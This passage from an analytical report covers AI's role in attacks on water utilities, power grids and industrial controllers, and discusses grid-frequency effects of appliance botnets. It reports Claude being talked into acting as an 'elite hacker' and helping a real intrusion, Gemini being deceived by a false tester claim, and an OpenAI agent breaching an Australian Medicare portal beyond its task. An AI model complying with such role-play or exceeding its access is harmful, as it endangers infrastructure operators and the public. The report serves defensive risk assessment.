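| Three best models | About 90% each |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos sells OT security testing, so alarming results are good for its business. It also did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check why some frontier models did worse than an open-weight one. The frontier models may have been less capable, refused some requests or worked poorly with the test setup. Thomas said the setup was fairly simple and that a better one could have helped the models. This is plausible, given that supporting software changed Booz Allen's ranking.

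The open-weight figure of 36.2% matters more than it may seem to, because an attacker can run such a model as often as they like. If each attempt had an independent 36.2% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one good plan about 89% of the time, roughly matching the best models. The true figure could be lower, since a model may repeat the same mistake on the same target. The attacker would also have to recognise the good plan among the five, which takes some of the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

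A sound plan can also fail in execution. If a plan has ten steps and each works 90% of the time on real equipment, all ten will work on the first try only about 35% of the time. An AI agent can retry failed steps, but each retry gives staff another chance to notice the attack.

In a September 2026 test on real controllers, researchers at Vedere Labs, part of the security company Forescout, used Claude to adapt an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They already had the exploit for one programmable logic controller (PLC) and wanted it to work on a different model. Water utilities are among the users of these devices, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026). The researchers succeeded after 8 hours and 32 minutes, and the AI fees cost $535.74, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake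 of Siemens advisories*. They still needed considerable expertise to get past dead ends and false leads.

The time and cost alone do not establish the uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available resources. Measuring it would require equally skilled researchers to attempt the same job without AI. The test is better evidence that AI can help experts than that it can replace them.

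The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) reports that the researchers also destroyed some of their hardware by accident. A similar accident at a small utility without a spare controller could disable automatic control of its pump, even if the intruder had intended only to look around. The intruder would also lose a way to control the pump, which would hinder an attacker who wanted to do something more precise.

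Booz Allen came closest to testing a complete industrial attack. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, the agents reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

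This is the strongest evidence here that unfamiliar equipment no longer offers much protection by itself. The agents' speed can't be fairly compared with the six months in Ukraine, because the attackers there had to stay hidden in three working companies and prepare a coordinated blackout, while the agents worked in a laboratory. Moving equipment also doesn't necessarily damage it. Closing a valve may do no harm or may burst a pipe, depending on the pressure behind it and the safety devices around it.

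### The gap between a plan and physical damage

Each test gave the AI a head start and stopped short of damage to a working plant.

| Test | What the AI started with | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Access to the network | Completing a simulated attack on a range focused on OT |
| Zero Energy | An unintended foothold, but no login | Compromising a simulated office network |
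| Frenos | Information about the target | A complete attack plan |
| Forescout | A working exploit for another PLC and expert guidance | Running the adapted exploit on a second PLC |
| Booz Allen's OT laboratory | A breach at the edge of the network | Meeting set objectives, including moving equipment |

None of the tests had an AI attempt a whole attack on a waterworks, from start to finish, so they don't show whether AI can now wreck one. The best results can't be combined to show that it can, because the models, targets and starting conditions all differed, and success in one test does not supply what the AI was given at the start of the next. For example, control of the simulated company in Zero Energy would not reveal how a real utility had wired its pump.

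The size of the gap also depends on the kind of damage. Stopping a pump takes little understanding of the process, and the Booz Allen result suggests that an AI agent could do it at a poorly defended site. If the tank holds six hours of water and the staff can run the pump by hand, the town may hardly notice. Destroying the pump, or making the water unsafe without anyone noticing, is much harder because the attacker would have to know the equipment's limits, get past safety devices that may not be on the network, and keep operators from stepping in.

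Attackers can also practise breaking into office networks more easily than damaging a plant. Computers can simulate an office network well, and a model can attack the simulation thousands of times for a modest fee. Learning whether a command will break a particular pump may require a similar pump or a very good simulation. The group behind the Ukrainian blackout probably tested its tools on its own equipment, and attackers who use a language model would still have that expense.

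AI has therefore probably helped attackers more with crude disruption than with lasting physical damage. Crude disruption can still be serious if a utility lacks stored water, a spare controller or staff on duty who can operate the equipment by hand. If each attempt also takes little effort with AI, attackers can try many utilities without first finding out which ones have these weaknesses.

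## Incidents at water, energy and public services, 2025 to 2026

So far, the heaviest known use of AI and the worst physical effects have come in different incidents. In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems, and some utilities lost pressure or told customers to boil their water. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. Six months earlier, an intruder at a Mexican water utility relied on AI for most of the technical work but never reached the pumps.

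### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. The victims included the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area, whose office network the intruder entered in January.

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found publicly available evidence of the break-ins while testing new ways to observe hackers online. The evidence included long conversations between the intruder and Anthropic's Claude. According to a news report that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the intruder wrote in Spanish and told Claude to act as an elite hacker. Claude at first warned of malicious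 intent, but it eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved.

Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to seek attention. But a second company, Dragos, also examined the attack on the water utility at Gambit's request. Dragos reviewed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

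Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the intruder used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and repair the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote ran to 17,000 lines, with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. All of it drew on published techniques. Dragos estimates that Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks. This estimate is an expert's judgement, since nobody tested how long a similar intruder would take without AI.

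The intruder had asked Claude to survey the office network without mentioning industrial equipment. Within hours, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control systems and the office and has a web page for monitoring and controlling equipment. Claude worked out what the gateway was for and recommended it as a priority target. The page required only a password, so Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically in two rounds. Every attempt failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had accessed any control system or gained a view of the industrial process, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

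By the removal test, AI mattered here mainly as a source of knowledge. An intruder familiar with industrial software would probably have spotted the gateway too, but this one showed no real knowledge of OT and had not set out to attack it. Claude proposed guessing passwords, a very old method, and an ordinary login page stopped the attempt. Dragos concludes that current AI models offer no new capabilities specific to OT, and it has not seen AI carry out attacks on OT by itself. That conclusion may not hold for newer models, because Booz Allen's agents have since moved equipment in a laboratory.

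Dragos also argues that prevention alone will protect OT less and less well, so owners need to monitor their control networks. The concern is reasonable, although Dragos sells such monitoring and prevention worked in Monterrey. If AI routinely points out industrial equipment to people who came to steal files, more intruders will try to reach it, and some will find it protected by a weaker password.

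### The July 2026 attacks on US water systems

On a Monday morning in late July, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that crews took the plant offline, asked the town's roughly 1,700 residents to save water and drew on a storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Braham had stored water and staff who could run the pump by hand, both of which the imaginary utility with its tank on a hill would need in such an attack.

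Attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota at about the same time. The town of Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight. New Jersey and Michigan also had outages.

*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a warning that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency issued on July 30, outlines the attackers' method. They connected to PLCs exposed to the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, which requires no understanding of water treatment. Changing the address disconnects the PLC from the operator's screen, and changing the password prevents staff from logging in to correct it.

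The effect depended on what the PLC did and whether staff could switch to manual operation. If a PLC only monitored equipment, the utility could no longer use it to check that equipment. If it controlled a pump, the pump could stop. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

At least one organisation also found altered programs on its PLCs at several sites. This is potentially worse than a lockout, which staff notice quickly, because a pump running an altered program may appear normal until the water reaches a level at which the program does the wrong thing.

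Some owners may not have known that their equipment was exposed. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors and contractors had installed cellular modems that might not appear in a utility's records or routine security scans. The FBI and EPA added that outside companies had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker who found one weak setup could look for it at the same company's other customers. Some of the devices still had their default username and password.

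The published totals count either targeted systems or attacks. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA later confirmed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems in at least 12 states during July. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and three in Georgia, among others. A targeted system did not necessarily lose service, so CISA's total is an upper limit on how many of the systems it counted were disrupted.

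CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. SecureWorld goes further and describes them as largely attempts at reconnaissance and access. That understates their effect, because an attacker who locks staff out of a working controller has already interfered with the plant. Still, the harm was mild. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. The known targets also made up fewer than one in a thousand of the country's public water systems. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, was struck by the number hit at once, and told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall another case with so many targets and real operational effects.

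### Whether the water attackers used AI

Neither the FBI and EPA warning nor CISA's alert of July 30 mentions AI. The attackers would not have needed AI, since ordinary scans can find exposed controllers and anyone can try a default password. Under the removal test, these attacks therefore do not count as convergence between AI and industrial controllers.

The attackers may still have used AI, perhaps to write a script that changed passwords on many devices at once. A PLC would look the same afterwards whether a person or a model had written the script. In Monterrey, investigators could read the intruder's conversations with Claude, but the public evidence on the water attacks consists mostly of what the attackers did to the victims' equipment, which reveals little about how they prepared. That evidence doesn't establish whether AI played a part, so the attacks are not proof of what AI can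 do.

Some news coverage has treated two campaigns as one. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) says that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. The script targeted Siemens controllers, whereas the FBI had seen the activity in the water attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers. Both are PLCs, but a script written for one would not normally work on the other.

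### How firm the attribution to Iran is

Iran had a motive and a record of cyberattacks. The United States had been at war with it since February 28, 2026. In April, US agencies publicly blamed Iran-affiliated hackers for an earlier campaign against water, energy and government facilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US Warns of Iran-Linked Cyber Hacks on Water, Energy Systems* (2026). The agencies compared that campaign to attacks in 2023 by CyberAv3ngers, a group with ties to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Its targets that year included a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where it made the controllers display anti-Israel messages.

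US investigators soon found in a preliminary analysis that Iranian hackers were probably responsible for the July attacks as well, according to *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that intelligence agencies also considered Iran the likely culprit but had not reached a definitive conclusion. President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" officials, as quoted in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (Schneier, 2026). Blaming Minnesota's officials does not explain why systems in at least six other states failed in the same week.

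As of August 12, the US government had not officially named anyone as responsible for the attacks. McLaughlin reported that day that CyberAv3ngers had not claimed them, while CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* says that it had. The group may have made its claim after McLaughlin's report. The claim would be weak evidence that it was responsible because, as CSIS points out, Iranian groups publicise and sometimes exaggerate their attacks to spread fear.

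Much of the public case for who carried out the attacks rests on their pattern. The security company Tenable found the pattern consistent with CyberAv3ngers but did not attribute the attacks to the group. CSIS is more confident and treats the choice of PLCs as revealing who was responsible. That choice is weaker evidence than it may appear, because exposed PLCs with default passwords are among the easiest industrial targets and anyone could copy the method. There may be better evidence that is not public. An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the activity to the Revolutionary Guard, but outsiders cannot check this.

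In December 2026, Monitum OT's *Iran-linked group tracked as TGR-STA-1128 targets water and energy control systems* (2026) reported that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was tracking CyberAv3ngers as TGR-STA-1128. The group was running a sustained campaign against exposed control systems at water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. This makes an Iranian role in the July attacks more plausible, though it isn't an official finding about them.

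Iran is therefore probably responsible, but public evidence does not prove it. It is even less clear who, if anyone, gave the order. CSIS notes that the war had damaged Iran's communications and divided its leadership, so mid-level operators may have acted without orders from senior leaders.

### AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers

On August 19, 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), that attackers are using AI to write scripts that exploit Siemens PLCs. The scripts draw on public information and freely available automation software, and the attackers disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. Some can both read and write a PLC's data and program. The main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

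The advisory reports no outage or damage, but the agencies judge that the attackers are studying their targets and testing their scripts so that they can cause disruption later. CSIS, by contrast, interprets the July water attacks as disruption by people using whatever access they could get.

The agencies state that AI wrote the scripts but don't publish their evidence, which may be the attackers' intercepted communications or signs of AI in the code. They also say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time such work takes, but they give no measurements. The claim is plausible for these scripts, which exploit known flaws and missing passwords and rely on existing software. Adapting an exploit to a new PLC is harder, and Forescout's researchers still needed considerable expertise to do it with Claude.

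Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, makes a similar argument in an interview for *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). He said that AI had made it quicker to get from a published flaw to a working script for people who couldn't have written one themselves. He also called the reconnaissance the first half of an attack and said that the second half takes little effort. That is probably true of locking staff out of a PLC, but not of destroying a machine.

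The advisory doesn't name the attackers. Greig writes that the activity it describes appears to extend the water campaign to other sectors, and the agencies describe the Siemens activity as one part of a wider threat to PLCs. Neither statement establishes that the same people are responsible. Until someone publishes evidence of a link, the Siemens scripts cannot show that AI caused the trouble in Braham or Clayton County.

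### The UK power plant

The Sunday Telegraph reported that an attack by hackers linked to Iran shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026. The government responded that an incident had affected "a small-scale energy generator" and had never put the wider energy system at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). In that response, the government did not confirm how long the plant was down or who was responsible.

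Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* reports that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, called it a "cyber incident" but did not name the plant. According to the Telegraph, the incident was reported to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that handles such attacks, but the Irish Times says the centre is understood to have had no reports of outages from regulated operators of power stations. Both accounts may be accurate if the plant is too small for those regulations to apply.

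Nobody has published how the attackers got in or whether they touched the plant's controls. The owner might have stopped the plant as a precaution after finding an intruder in the office network, and could have spent much of the four days checking equipment before restarting it. The length of the shutdown therefore doesn't show how skilled the attackers were. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. There is no public evidence that AI was involved.

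### AI agents at energy companies and Medicare

Also in July 2026, an open-source agent framework, software for running AI agents, reportedly breached at least seven energy companies. The claim deserves little weight without the original research. "Breached" could mean anything from a stolen office password to control of a turbine, and "agent" could mean software that ran the whole attack or only carried out a person's orders.

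An AI agent can also break into a system without a human attacker. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

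The Medicare breach involved no industrial equipment, but it exposes a gap in how planners assess risk. They usually start with the probability that someone will attempt an attack, which analysts estimate from motives such as war or money. Governments try to lower that probability with threats and sanctions. This approach doesn't apply to an agent that gets past a barrier while working on a task for its owner, though limits on what the agent can reach, strong logins and prompt reporting still do. The reporting delay is troubling because the operator of a breached system can't check for damage until it knows about the breach.

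A similar accident at a waterworks is still hypothetical. An agent collecting data on tank levels might find an exposed PLC and change a setting to make the device respond. Forescout's accident with its own hardware shows that equipment can be damaged unintentionally.

| Case | Role of AI | Evidence for that role | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Main technical tool; picked out the industrial gateway | Strong: conversations with Claude and more than 350 files | None; the intruder stole data |
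| US water systems, July 2026 | None shown | None | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices, manual operation |
| Siemens controllers, advisory AA26-231A | Wrote attack scripts | Moderate: five agencies state it but do not publish their proof | None reported |
| UK power plant | None shown | None; the method is not public | Reported four-day shutdown of a small generator |
| At least seven energy companies | An agent framework reportedly made the breaches | Weak | Unknown |
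| Australian Medicare portal | The agent itself made the breach, with no human attacker | Fairly strong: the prime minister acknowledged the incident | None reported |

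## Networked devices and drones as routes to physical damage

An attacker can use drones or customers' appliances to harm the power grid without entering any of the power company's networks. The American water utilities attacked in July 2026 owned the controllers that the attackers reached, and could unplug them or change their passwords. A power company has no such control over its customers' heaters, car chargers and solar panels, though together these can draw or supply as much power as several large power stations. It also can't stop drones from flying over a substation by putting a fence around it.

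### How a jump in demand slows the grid

A power grid stores very little electricity, and its frequency shows how well supply matches demand from moment to moment. The alternating current completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 in North America. The heavy rotors of conventional generators spin in step with it. When demand suddenly jumps, the extra energy at first comes from the rotors' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A sudden drop in demand speeds them up and raises the frequency.

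The initial rate of frequency change is

*ΔP × f₀ / (2 × H × S)*

where *ΔP* is the sudden gap between demand and supply, *f₀* is the normal frequency and *S* is the combined capacity of the running generators. *H*, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply that full capacity. The 2 appears because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so losing 1% of the energy costs only about 0.5% of the speed.

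On a 50 Hz grid with *H* = 4 seconds and *S* = 30 gigawatts (GW), a sudden 1 GW rise in demand makes the frequency start to fall at 1 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.21 Hz per second. An attacker could cause that rise by switching on 500,000 heaters of 2 kilowatts (kW) each, provided they were all off beforehand. On a cold evening when half of the heaters are already running, the attacker would need control of a million.

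If the fall continued at that rate, the grid's frequency would drop by one hertz in about five seconds. Halving the inertia constant *H* would double the rate. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries usually connect through electronics and add little inertia unless their makers program them to imitate it. So the same heaters could do more harm on a bright, windy afternoon, when few conventional generators are running.

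### Reserves and automatic load shedding

The formula describes only the first moments of the fall in frequency. Within seconds, automatic controls raise the generators' output, which stops the fall, and over the next few minutes further controls and spare generators bring the frequency back to normal. Operators also have to keep the grid running after the loss of any single component, a rule known as N−1. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, cite Texas, which keeps at least 2.7 GW in reserve in case two nuclear units stop at once. That is well above the 1 GW in the heater example.

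If the reserves fall short, automatic load shedding begins. Relays cut off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest, sparing hospitals and similar users. In the settings that Huang and colleagues used for a 60 Hz grid, relays disconnect 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, a total of 15% at 58.9 Hz and a total of 25% at 58.3 Hz. Generators disconnect to avoid damage after two seconds at 58 Hz and immediately at 57.5 Hz. Each generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse, so load shedding has to stop the frequency from falling before that happens.

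### The 2018 simulations of an appliance botnet

A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices that one attacker controls remotely. The Mirai botnet of 2016 grew to about 600,000 devices, mostly small ones such as cameras and routers. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) asked what an attacker could do with a botnet of air conditioners, water heaters and ovens. They estimated that the smart thermostats in North American homes in 2018 would control 35 GW of electricity demand if each home used its thermostat to run two 1 kW air conditioners.

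They assumed that the attacker already controlled the devices and simulated five kinds of attack on two grid models. One is a standard, highly simplified model of the western North American grid, with nine junctions and 315 megawatts (MW) of demand, which researchers use to study frequency. The other is a detailed model of the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008, with about 20 GW of demand, and is suited to studying overloaded lines.

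| Attack | Grid model | Air conditioners needed (1 kW each) | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden 30% rise in demand | Small western model | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Sudden 10–20% rise while operators restart the grid after a blackout | Small western model | 30,000–60,000 | The restart fails |
| 1% rise in demand | Poland, 2008 | 210,000 | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand goes unserved |
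| Demand moved between places, with the total unchanged | Poland, 2008 | 80,000 | 77 lines fail and 85% of demand goes unserved |
| 1.5% rise in one region and 1.5% fall in its neighbour | Poland, 2008, altered to have five regions | 60,000 | The lines joining the two regions fail |
| Slow 5% rise at peak hours | Poland, 2004 | 1 million | Generating costs rise by up to 20% |

The large Polish failures came mainly from overloaded lines, not from changes in frequency. Power divides among lines according to their electrical properties, so operators can't choose its route, and a small rise in demand can overload a line that is nearly full. When a relay switches off that line, its power shifts to others, which may overload in turn. The condition of the grid mattered more than the size of the botnet. With the 2004 data, when fewer lines were close to their limits, a 1% rise in demand caused one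 line failure and no outages. Even a 10% rise that year cut off 46% of demand, less than the 1% rise did with the 2008 data.

The figure of 90,000 air conditioners applies to a model about the size of a small city's supply, but the real western grid is hundreds of times larger. At the same ratio of roughly 300 air conditioners per megawatt, a 100 GW grid would require 30 million.

Soltan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They didn't fully model protections such as load shedding, so the cascades they simulated may be a worst case. Air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand difficult, although water heaters have no such delay. The devices also have to be in the area the target grid serves, but most botnets are scattered around the world.

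### The 2019 reply

Huang and colleagues repeated the exercise with the protections included. On the small western model, a sudden 15% rise in demand without load shedding caused every generator to disconnect and blacked out the model grid. With load shedding, relays cut off 15% of demand, the frequency recovered and no generator disconnected.

They then simulated attacks on a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 junctions and about 82 GW of demand, and none blacked out the whole grid. A 1% rise in demand, or about 820,000 air conditioners, lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 Hz and overloaded no lines. A 10% rise, which would take more than eight million air conditioners, triggered one round of load shedding and no cascade. A 30% rise, using 24 million air conditioners, caused relays to shed the full 25% of load in part of the grid. The frequencies of different regions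 also drifted apart, leaving separate islands that would be more vulnerable to the next fault. A sudden 30% fall in demand disconnected a quarter of generation before the frequency settled near 60 Hz.

Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1% rise in demand could bring down the Polish model. They suspect that the model did not meet the N−1 rule, which requires operators to be ready to lose their largest generator. That is a strong objection to the most alarming of the 2018 results. However, they acknowledge that real grids sometimes fail to meet the rule without their operators knowing, because a protective device has the wrong settings.

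Two of the study's results are less reassuring. First, load shedding is itself an outage, even if the grid survives. In the 10% attack, it cut off 5% of demand, or about 4 GW, enough to supply many homes. Second, in one test the attacker raised demand by 10%, then cut it by nearly twice as much once the frequency began to recover. The frequency settled at 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators disconnect immediately. But in the study's settings, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds at 61.6 Hz or higher, so they would have disconnected unless the frequency fell within that time.

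Huang and colleagues also spread every attack evenly across the grid, so they did not test the kind that needed the fewest devices in the 2018 study. Those attacks raise demand in one place and lower it in another to overload particular lines. Outsiders cannot repeat the Huang study because the operator required the researchers to keep the grid's identity secret. The two studies suggest that a national blackout from hijacked appliances is unlikely on a well-run grid, but the threat from a botnet concentrated around a weak line remains largely unexamined.

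### Solar panels, batteries and car chargers

Much of the household energy equipment introduced since 2019 is more powerful than a heater. A typical home car charger draws about 7 kW, so roughly 143,000 of them could produce the 1 GW jump if the cars were plugged in and waiting to charge. A home battery can switch from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW, a swing of 10 kW, so 100,000 batteries could produce a 1 GW swing. Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. Switching off 200,000 inverters of 5 kW each in full sun would remove 1 GW of supply, which affects the frequency in the same way as a jump in demand, but switching them off at night would have no effect.

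*Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) points to known flaws in solar inverters and car chargers. In March 2025, Forescout published 46 flaws in products from three large inverter makers and argued that attackers could use some of them to control many inverters at once. The makers' online services are a particular concern because someone who breaks into one may be able to send commands to a whole fleet without hijacking each device.

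Batteries can also protect the grid. They can respond to a falling frequency in a fraction of a second, faster than a steam turbine, and some grid operators pay battery owners for this service. An operator could help stop a drop in frequency using the same remote control that would let an attacker cause one.

Today's botnets have enough devices for a serious attack on a power grid, but the devices use too little power. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had launched attacks of about 30 terabits per second on websites and networks (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets*). The botnets had taken over more than three million devices, including video recorders, cameras and Wi-Fi routers (SecurityWeek, *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation*). Routers and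 cameras also accounted for more than 93% of targeted attacks on networked devices in data from the security company Zscaler (Pogorelec, 2026, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*). If each device uses about 10 watts, three million of them use 30 MW, spread over the whole world, so switching them all on or off would hardly disturb any large grid.

A hijacked router could let an attacker reach the car charger on the same home network. Owners may also be unable to keep intruders out, because a stronger password does not protect against a manufacturer that sells access to criminals. In November 2026 Google disrupted a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices and linked the back door in their built-in software to the manufacturer, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). A maker of heaters or inverters could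 also sell access to its devices, though there is no public evidence that one has.

Most botnet operators also have a financial reason not to attack the power grid. *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a botnet that sells the internet bandwidth of hijacked TV boxes, more than 100,000 of which are active each day. A blackout would switch off the boxes and stop the income. A hostile government would not care about the lost income, and could rent or seize such a botnet. No publicly known attack has yet used hijacked appliances to disrupt a power grid.

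### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

Attackers have damaged control equipment at many small energy sites at once. On December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, as well as a manufacturer and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

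Each farm had an internet-facing device that acted as a firewall and handled remote logins, and none required multi-factor authentication. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. The attackers then used default passwords to reach equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted the files on others.

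The companies that run the local grids lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but concluded that even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. At the large heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-wiping program.

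A smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, fared worse. Its staff at first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance that day, and CERT Polska took more than three months to work out what had happened. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers had gone through one of the wind farms to reach a private mobile network that the local grid company used to communicate with many sites. A wrong setting let any device on that network contact any other. The attackers scanned it, found a PLC at the plant that still had its default password, and used it to enter the plant's control network. After looking around for a week, they stopped several other PLCs and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and customers lost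 neither heat nor electricity.

The wind farm mattered mainly because it shared a network with a more important plant. In its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), CERT Polska says this is the first real attack it knows of to enter industrial controls through a private mobile network, and that the faulty setting was common in Poland and probably elsewhere. Each new wind or solar site that joins such a network gives attackers another way to reach all the others. Operators can prevent this by blocking devices on the network from contacting one another and treating the network as no safer than the open internet.

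AI played at most a small part in the attacks. At the farms, the attackers appear to have used a simple script that damaged devices in the order of their network addresses and skipped the rest of a group when one attempt failed. CERT Polska found probable AI-written code only at the manufacturer, in a data-wiping program with nonsensical comments. The program overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

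The attackers' identity is not certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* connects the attacks to Sandworm, which other investigators blamed for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. CERT Polska found only general similarities to Sandworm's tools. The servers and routers used in the attack point instead to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, which the FBI links to Russia's security service, the FSB.

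### What AI adds to attacks through devices

Finding vulnerable devices takes little AI. Mirai's makers collected hundreds of thousands of devices within months by trying default passwords, and the Polish attackers also relied on default passwords. There is some evidence that AI now helps less skilled people do this work. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a man who told Google's AI agent that he was an authorised security tester and then used it to build a botnet. The botnet was small, so the case shows that AI can lower the skill needed, but not that it produces larger botnets than Mirai, which was built without it.

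AI could make the most difference by adapting attack code to different devices. An attacker who wants to control a gigawatt of heaters or inverters in one country will probably need to compromise several brands, each with its own software. Studying them all takes time, as it does with rare industrial controllers. Forescout's researchers have used Claude to adapt an exploit from one PLC to another, and nothing obvious would prevent a similar effort with home chargers. This argument still rests on analogy, because nobody has published a test on a large mix of household devices.

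The weakest claim is that AI would help attackers time an attack. Grid operators publish live figures for demand and for the share of power from each source, so a person can pick a vulnerable hour by reading a website. More complicated attacks would adjust the load as the grid's frequency changed, but a short program can do that by following a feedback rule, and Soltan and colleagues cite research on such attacks from before today's AI models. AI might help an attacker work out which neighbourhoods to switch on and off to overload a particular line, but that would require good data on the lines, which operators do not usually publish. In August 2026, Joe Security, a company that analyses malicious software, published a study of *ToxNetV2*, which it calls an AI-assisted botnet controller. This suggests criminals are trying AI for managing hijacked devices, though that is a very different task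 from timing an attack on a grid.

### What AI gives drones

An ordinary drone navigates by satellite signals and sends video to a pilot by radio. Defenders can jam both, but AI can make a drone less dependent on them.

A drone can navigate without satellites by using software that tracks how features on the ground move across the camera's view and estimates how far the drone has flown. Small errors accumulate, so if the estimate is off by 2%, a drone that has flown 10 kilometres may be 200 metres from where it should be, which is enough to miss a substation. The software can correct the error by matching camera images to stored images of the terrain.

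Near the end of the flight, a target recognition model trained on pictures can pick out an object and steer the drone towards it, so the drone can finish the attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. Coordination software can divide targets among several drones and reassign targets when a drone is lost, which lets one person manage more drones than they could fly by hand.

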